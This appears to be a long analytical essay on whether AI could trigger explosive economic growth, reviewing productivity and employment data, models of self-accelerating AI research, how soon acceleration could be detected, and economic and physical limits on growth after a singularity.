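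Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no decisive evidence overall of a transformation as of May. It classed seven series as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. Real interest rates were the one series that moved.

Six of the 12 series show some evidence, but the thresholds for the ratings are lower than their names suggest. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates what could have happened afterwards if the series had stayed at its 2010 level, and compares the simulations with the actual result. A result in the top 20% counts as mild evidence and one in the top 5% as strong. If nothing had changed and the series were independent, we should expect two or three of the 12 to reach at least the mild rating by chance, and six or more would do so about 2% of the time.

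That 2% is less impressive because the series aren't really independent and are compared with their 2010 levels rather than their earlier trends. Several measure overlapping kinds of spending on computers and software, and a series that has risen steadily since the 1990s can earn a strong rating without speeding up. The lab chose this comparison deliberately, because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence. Both strong ratings went to series that are continuing a long rise. That rise fits an approaching singularity, but it also fits whatever was driving the series before chatbots existed.

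The electronics series is a more demanding test. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier down the chain. This share would approach 100% if machines could make more machines without human help, and investment alone could then keep growth going. So far the share is flat or falling slightly.

### Productivity and jobs

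Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic about productivity than his lab's ratings suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw a productivity revival in the United States and a shift from experimenting with AI to relying on it. He had found a small group of heavy users who automated entire streams of work and finished in hours what used to take weeks. His view and the ratings could both be right, because a real improvement in productivity can still fall within the range of the past few decades.

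It is less clear that the improvement came from technology. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Luck argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labour inputs could account for all of the recent rise in total factor productivity. He also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, and which rose by only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. One year's figure is far too noisy to extrapolate, but it does not support the idea of an AI boom.

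Managers report much the same. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, executives spent only about an hour and a half a week using AI. The article compares AI with the personal computer, which did little for productivity until firms reorganized around it. Much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to manage deliveries and stock.

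The clearest change so far is among young workers. The Stanford lab tracks employment through the payroll records of 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, the gap between the two groups had reached about 18%. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

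Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but it was no different at firms that encouraged the use of AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. An economy that no longer needed human labour would show employment falling, or at least pay falling relative to output, far beyond that group.

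The official productivity figures and the Stanford payroll data cover only the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that US firms were ahead of those in Britain, Germany and Australia in adopting AI, so an acceleration would probably appear in US output before it appeared in gross world product. It has not appeared in US output or productivity figures.

### How fast AI is improving

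AI itself is improving much faster. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues report, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, the computing power used to train new models four- to fivefold, and the revenue of AI companies about threefold.

Gains in the systems' capability are harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. Both measures have flaws. The paper's estimates imply that the index should rise by about 16 to 18 points a year if algorithms and training compute keep improving at their recent rates, but a point on the index has no fixed value in dollars.

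The companies' own figures on research are also rising, though they measure very different things.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity gain in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on internal coding, over six months | Up 100 times |
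| Time that OpenAI's agents ran for each human workday, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 workdays |

Measures further from finished research tend to give larger numbers. Merging eight times as much code does not mean an engineer has made eight times as many discoveries, and an agent that runs for three days may produce nothing useful. Li and colleagues, who report the 3.1 workdays, note that OpenAI was also adding computing power during that period and still needed people to steer the work.

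Even counting mathematical results is hard. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer could count 722 manuscripts, 719 after the withdrawals, or 372 families, but none of these numbers shows how many of the ideas other mathematicians have checked and started to use.

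### Why GDP can stay ordinary

This is partly because a small sector can grow extremely fast with little effect on total growth. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and triples its output every year. It adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, too little to notice, then 0.6, 1.8 and more than 5 points in the next three. If AI were growing like this, normal GDP figures would not rule out a transition, because its effect would go from unnoticeable to obvious in about three years.

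However, most fast-growing industries slow down long before they dominate the economy, and AI could do the same if it improves mainly at the work that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is plausible in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. AI research could then accelerate for some time while work in hospitals and on building sites continued as before.

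This would appear in the figures as a growing gap between scores in easily checked subjects and results in ordinary businesses. The gap would not prove that the two were permanently separate. Better mathematics and software are valuable in themselves, and methods developed for them may later work elsewhere.

GDP also misses some of the value that AI creates, because it records what people pay for a chatbot rather than what it is worth to them. In one experiment cited in the paper, people said how much money they would want in exchange for giving up such tools, and their answers implied benefits well above the companies' revenue. Free help with homework or a letter makes people better off, but it does not build factories or pay for more chips, so it adds little to the feedback that could make growth explosive.

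### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that self-sustaining acceleration needs a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index, compared with about 9% now, comes from a short calculation. Progress accelerates by itself if

(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × gain per point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the ratio in brackets is about 1. The gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

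With a gain of 9%, the left-hand side is about 0.6. An improvement in AI therefore leads to a further improvement about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, so the effect dies away. Even so, once growth settles down, algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without help from AI. A loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make AI improve much faster than it otherwise would.

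The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper uses a threefold improvement a year, but it also lists other estimates, some of which cover only part of the training process.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If the estimate in the last row is right and nothing else changes, the present gain of 9% is enough. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, because companies now use so much computing power to run AI researchers. If effort were growing fivefold a year and algorithms were improving threefold, a gain of about 22% would be needed.

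Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding that the loop is below the threshold is best read as a central guess from incomplete data, with a good chance of being wrong. AI companies could improve this estimate considerably by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems, since almost no figures are available for the last.

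Even a measured acceleration might not last. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to make one of them almost free. Progress speeds up for a while, but the total cost can fall by at most half. Similarly, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. During a spurt, the data could look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion.

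### How soon an observer could tell

An AI company can look for acceleration in the timing of its own discoveries without waiting for the economy to speed up. Li and colleagues calculated how quickly a perfectly informed observer could tell steady progress from accelerating progress. The observer sees every improvement and when it arrives, and she knows the initial pace and exactly how much each improvement would raise the pace if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, she must decide which is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

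In the software example, with a scale exponent of 0.39, an improvement of 10% makes later improvements arrive 3.8% more often. That is too little to notice from one gap to the next, because the gaps vary randomly. After 20 improvements, however, they are arriving twice as often. If h is the size of each improvement, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / (0.39 × ln(1 + h))^(2/3)

This approximation gives 29 improvements of 10% or 129 of 1%, and the exact answers are 30 and 130. Improvements a tenth the size require only about four times as many observations, because the evidence grows with the cube of the number observed. It grows this fast because each new gap adds information and later gaps differ more from what steady progress would produce.

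| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Total gain in quality by then | Average time taken | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 9 days |

The months illustrate the mathematics and are not predictions, because they assume that AI already does all AI research and that software initially doubles every 4.5 months. Comparing the rows is more useful. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can recognize the acceleration while most of the time is still left, but if it comes in a few large ones, she recognizes it only when the process is nearly over.

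A real observer would probably need longer. If she does not know the initial pace, she may need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though the paper does not prove this. The calculation also assumes that the acceleration began with the first observation, but she would not know when it began. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily gentle, no fixed number of observations would reliably detect it. Nobody has a complete list of effective ideas with their dates, either.

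Real observers, however, can also measure the strength of the loop directly, by running experiments on how much each new model helps researchers. They could detect a strong loop this way before progress had accelerated enough to be visible in the timing of discoveries.

Even if we recognized the acceleration, it would be hard to predict when it would end. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, there is a 90% chance that the time left before the singularity is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. In the earlier example, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months at the outset and 2.1 to 7.1 months once the doubling time has fallen to one month. The range gets shorter, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end. Li and colleagues prove that this relative uncertainty never shrinks in their model, however close the singularity is, even for someone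 who knows every number in the equation.

Anyone who waits for clear evidence may therefore act too late. If a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place and should be ready before the singularity with 95% probability, work on it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when the AI systems take over the research, so the work would have to begin before then.

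### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of growth

Probabilities for an intelligence explosion are of little use in forecasting economic growth without a view on how AI affects the rest of the economy. In an illustrative calculation, Li and colleagues turned one of Ho and Whitfill's wide ranges for the returns to research into probabilities. They found a 74% chance that r is above 1, which would mean that fully automated research accelerates itself. If r is above 1, they put an even chance on the singularity coming within about 17 months and a 15% chance on it taking more than five years.

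Those numbers depend on historical data from one subfield of AI research, an assumed shape for the uncertainty, and an equation with no delays or shortages. They also assume full automation and don't account for the chance that AI systems never get that far. The 74% therefore applies only to a narrow question about software and is not the chance of explosive growth.

Forecasts of growth are much more cautious. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by a total of 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point of productivity growth a year. Executives know their own plans well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in three years, and the survey could not include firms that don't exist yet.

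Economists' longer forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about AI. The survey Davidson used, in which the average forecast was 2.1% a year, did not mention advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AI able to do most or all work arrives. The original singularity tests used trends that mostly predate modern AI, and implied a wait of about a century. Someone who thinks AI that capable is unlikely to arrive soon could accept all three results without contradiction.

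*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, finds that surveys of AI researchers are consistent with the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth. This is weak evidence, because almost any uncertain forecast of AI is consistent with that possibility. AI researchers may be the right people to ask whether machines will be able to do most jobs, but their expertise does not extend to how quickly firms would adopt the machines or what else would become scarce. The paper's economic argument is stronger. It reports that a broad range of models predict explosive growth if AI allows capital to substitute for labour.

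Financial markets reflect forecasts that people back with their own money. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so lenders should demand higher real interest rates if they expect explosive growth. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the ten-year real rate on US government bonds is elevated but not clearly outside its historical range. The lab reclassified the rate from neutral to mild evidence between the June and July editions of *Tracking the economic singularity*, but described it the same way in both.

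A rough calculation shows how much we can learn from the rate. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich, a common assumption in economics. If everyone were certain that incomes would grow by 30% a year for the next decade instead of 2%, the ten-year real rate would be about 28 percentage points higher. A 50% chance of such growth would raise it by about 6 points, but a 10% chance would raise it by only 1 point. If the fast growth did not start until the eighth year, the same 10% chance would add just half a point.

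Bond prices are good evidence that investors put the chance of explosive growth starting soon well below 50%, but poor evidence about whether they see a small chance or none, because changes in government borrowing or the economic outlook can easily move real interest rates by a percentage point. Fear of a catastrophe would also raise real rates, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

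## What can be said about the world after such a transition?

Someone who correctly predicted faster growth might still have no idea what people or machines would do with it. Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could know, because minds more capable than ours would be making the decisions. A few kinds of prediction are still possible despite his argument, but they tend to be very broad or to depend on conditions that may never hold.

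### Two arguments against foresight

Vinge encountered the problem while writing science fiction. He once tried to write something like a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that other writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their unimaginable civilizations millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now seemed to show them arriving soon.

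Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as people do, only much faster. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind, and Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Only the strong kind would prevent us from forecasting what comes after, because we could at least expect minds that were merely faster to want and do recognizable things.

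LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* argues that we can't forecast beyond a singularity because anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too.

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier without assuming superhuman minds. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the short proof that he added to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. He argued that we can't predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. To predict a discovery in full detail, we would have to state it, and then we would already have made it.

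### Predicting the result without the moves

Both arguments prove less than they seem to. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did. But they knew its moves would be aimed at winning, and they had good reason to think it would often win.

An example on LessWrong compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks one of the same 20 at random. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both players, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your forecast of the result therefore draws on knowledge that your forecast of the moves doesn't include.

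In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive, because you know where your friend is trying to go and that he can drive.

The method works only when we know the goal and a single capable party is pursuing it. Knowing that two players are both brilliant does little to help us predict which will win. An economy full of capable machines, companies and governments with conflicting aims looks more like a contest between such players.

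We can infer some things about an agent without knowing its final goal, though. An explorer who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Since nearly any ambitious project needs energy and materials, we can expect capable agents to seek both.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove every limit on prediction either. AI Impacts uses the example of a pinball. The uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. A superintelligence would face this limit too, unless it could keep nudging the ball.

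Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's wall with him on a mailing list. Finney took up the comparison of people to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is often a useful prediction. We might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond ours. Hanson thought the comparison with lower animals was misleading, because a goldfish can't think abstractly at all and people can.

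In his reply, Vinge mostly gave up the idea that we can't see past the singularity, and claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He even ranked scenarios by likelihood, putting a very abrupt takeoff first and no singularity at all second, in case people never learned to manage complex software. Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it does not rule out forecasting.

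Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so organizations already do things beyond any one person's understanding. He also imagined people dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist recorded only a modest rise in output. On that view, we could predict growth quite well while understanding almost nothing about the world that produced it.

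Popper's argument has a similar gap, because it concerns what people will discover, while a growth forecast concerns how much they will discover. Chip makers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would sustain it. Such a trend can stop at any time, so Popper was right that it isn't a law of history. But he accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and gave economics as an example.

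### How high is the ceiling?

Predicting only how fast the world would grow, and not what it would be like, is difficult for statistical reasons. Nobody has observations from the next growth regime, and even good data from its early years would help very little in predicting where it would end.

Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-curve. Ord writes the standard equation for one as

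dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the size of the economy, k is the growth rate it would have without any limit, and K is the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). When the economy is at 1% of its ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. If k is 3% a year, the economy grows at 2.97%.

| Output as a share of its ceiling | Growth per year | Years after reaching 1% |
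|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.9997% | −154 |
| 1% | 2.97% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 80 |
| 35% | 1.95% | 133 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 153 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 226 |

The economies in the first two rows can grow 10,000-fold and 100-fold. Their growth rates differ by 0.03 percentage points, while actual growth can easily vary by 1.5 points from one year to the next.

Suppose an observer knows that the initial growth rate, k, is exactly 3% a year and wants to tell an S-curve from endless exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If growth varies randomly by 1.5 percentage points a year, she has to wait until output reaches about 35% of the ceiling. That takes 133 years from the time output is at 1% of the ceiling, and growth falls to half its initial rate about 20 years later. If growth and the random variation were both ten times larger, she would have to wait until output reached about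 80% of the ceiling.

Real forecasters have to estimate k and K together, which is harder. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil used, tested this in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) by fitting some 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%. Few estimates of ancient output are that accurate. More importantly, by the time a curve reaches half its range, the growth rate has already fallen by half.

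Even that rule assumes that the process follows an S-curve and keeps following the same one. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-curve to the US census from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people, a little more than twice the 1910 population of 92 million. Their curve gave 149 million for 1950, within about 2% of the actual figure, but the population passed their ceiling in the late 1960s and is now well over 300 million.

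### Readings of an infinite forecast

Johansen and Sornette, who dated their own singularity to about 2052, thought that a curve that reaches infinity can still be informative. In a line that Roodman quotes, they wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Something that the equation could safely leave out has become too large to ignore, much as Newton's laws work well until objects approach the speed of light.

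On this reading, the equation must stop holding before the date at which it gives an infinite value. If it holds nearly that long, some factor it leaves out must take over before then, but we can't tell from the equation which factor. Ord adds that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of growth, because so much of the growth comes near the end.

Roodman noted that his equation leaves out delays in the spread of innovations, which keep output finite but still "stupendously big". It also fixes in advance how people divide output between consumption and investment, though they would surely reconsider if they saw output exploding. He added that the equation omits physical limits, since everything the economy does on Earth depends on a limited flow of usable energy, mostly from the sun.

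To see what this last omission might do, Roodman ran a simulation in which natural resources grew slowly on their own while economic activity used them up. At first the growing resources helped, and the explosion began about a thousand years earlier than it otherwise would have. Then output rose so fast that it consumed the resources, and production fell to zero.

Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, since people would probably respond before the end. But in the simulation, the same feedback can produce either vast wealth or collapse, depending on a term that has so little effect for most of history that it's hard to estimate from the historical record. He suspects the lesson of the infinities may be that the human system is unstable. That is a reason to expect larger changes than the last century's steady growth suggests, but it doesn't tell us their direction.

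The definition of output could also change. Roodman suggests that if AI systems are doing economics a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. A forecast that is right under one definition of output might then be off by a factor of a million under another.

### What physics rules out

The best-known calculation of the physical limits to growth is from Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concluded that the present growth rate can't last another 10,000 years.

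Output can grow without using more atoms, because it measures value and people can value one arrangement of atoms much more than another. Better arrangements account for a good deal of modern growth. But it is hard to believe that any arrangement could make a single atom worth more than everything the world now produces in a year.

Energy sets a much nearer limit if energy use grows in step with output. The world uses about 20 trillion watts. Sunlight delivers about 8,700 times that much power to the Earth, and the sun emits about 19 trillion times as much in total. The table shows how long growth could continue before reaching each limit.

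| Growth | All sunlight reaching Earth | The sun's whole output | Karnofsky's 3 × 10^70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 460 years | 1,540 years | 8,200 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 117 years | 620 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 6 months | 20 months | 9 years |

Using energy more efficiently would postpone these dates, but surprisingly little. If each unit of output needed only a thousandth of the energy, growth could continue for another 350 years at 2%, 26 years at 30%, or 20 weeks at Hanson's pace. We can therefore infer more from physical limits about a fast regime than about a slow one, because they allow centuries of growth like today's but would soon end growth as fast as Hanson forecasts.

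Moving into space would help only for a while, because nothing travels faster than light. A civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so the resources within its reach grow at a rate of 3/t. That rate is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. The last figure is about the growth rate of the world economy around 5000 BCE.

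### Ordinary economics in a strange world

Physics gives only outer limits. For more detail, a forecaster can assume one new technology and use familiar economics to work out its consequences. Hanson did this in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, or "em", on a computer, and that nobody has yet built other machines as capable.

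Much of the book follows from how cheaply people could copy ems. Suppose, to use invented figures, that running an em costs $2,000 a year and office workers earn $60,000. Anyone who makes another copy of a good worker can gain up to $58,000 a year, so people keep making copies until pay falls close to $2,000. This is Malthus's reasoning, with copying in place of births. Hanson expected wages near subsistence, a workforce copied mostly from a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and an economy that doubled every month or so. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working and would have to live on their investments.

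Economists who accept the same technology can still disagree about the society it would produce. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that owners would choose the most docile people to copy and treat the copies as slaves. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, doubted that competition would leave ems as recognizably human as Hanson described. Both objections concern questions that economics doesn't settle, such as who owns an em, what the law allows and how far engineers can alter a mind.

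A larger difficulty is that the book's main assumption is looking less likely. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems trained on data already do a growing share of AI research. Hanson's detailed account of em families, cities and customs probably doesn't tell us much about such systems. His argument about wages applies better, because it assumes only workers that cost little to copy and can do most jobs. But it fails wherever governments limit copying or customers insist on a human being.

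Such reasoning also quickly becomes less likely to be right as steps are added. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of being right. Forecasting a single step, such as the effect of cheap copying on wages, is much safer than forecasting a whole scenario that depends on it.

### The inflection after the next

Hanson expected the em era to last only a year or two before something even stranger replaced it. But he thought a typical em might run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so two years would feel to it like 2,000. An economy that doubled every month would seem to double about every 83 years, which is slower than our own growth seems to us. Em economists might have what felt like centuries to study their growth regime and forecast the next one.

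We have no data on the world after such a transition, and extending Hanson's sequence of growth regimes is a poor substitute. His three past speed-ups gave a 95% range of 4 to 48 days for the next regime's doubling time. The same calculation for the regime after that gives 13 minutes to 14 hours. If we leave out the growth of animal brains and use only the two human transitions, the range widens to between about one second and 13 months.

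Roodman points out that a continuing series of such revolutions would end in a singularity. Suppose each regime lasts nine doublings and each speed-up multiplies the growth rate by about 180. A regime that doubles every two weeks then lasts 18 weeks, the next lasts about 17 hours, and the one after that lasts about six minutes. All the later regimes together last a few seconds.

Energy limits would stop this sequence. If energy use grows as fast as output, output can double about 13 times before it needs all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The first fast regime would use nine of those doublings, and the second would use the other four in its first eight hours. Greater efficiency or industry in space could allow more doublings, but the sequence needs an unlimited number.

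A later slowdown is therefore much easier to predict than a further acceleration. Its date is hard to predict, because growth can slow long before it reaches any physical limit, as population growth did in the 1960s.
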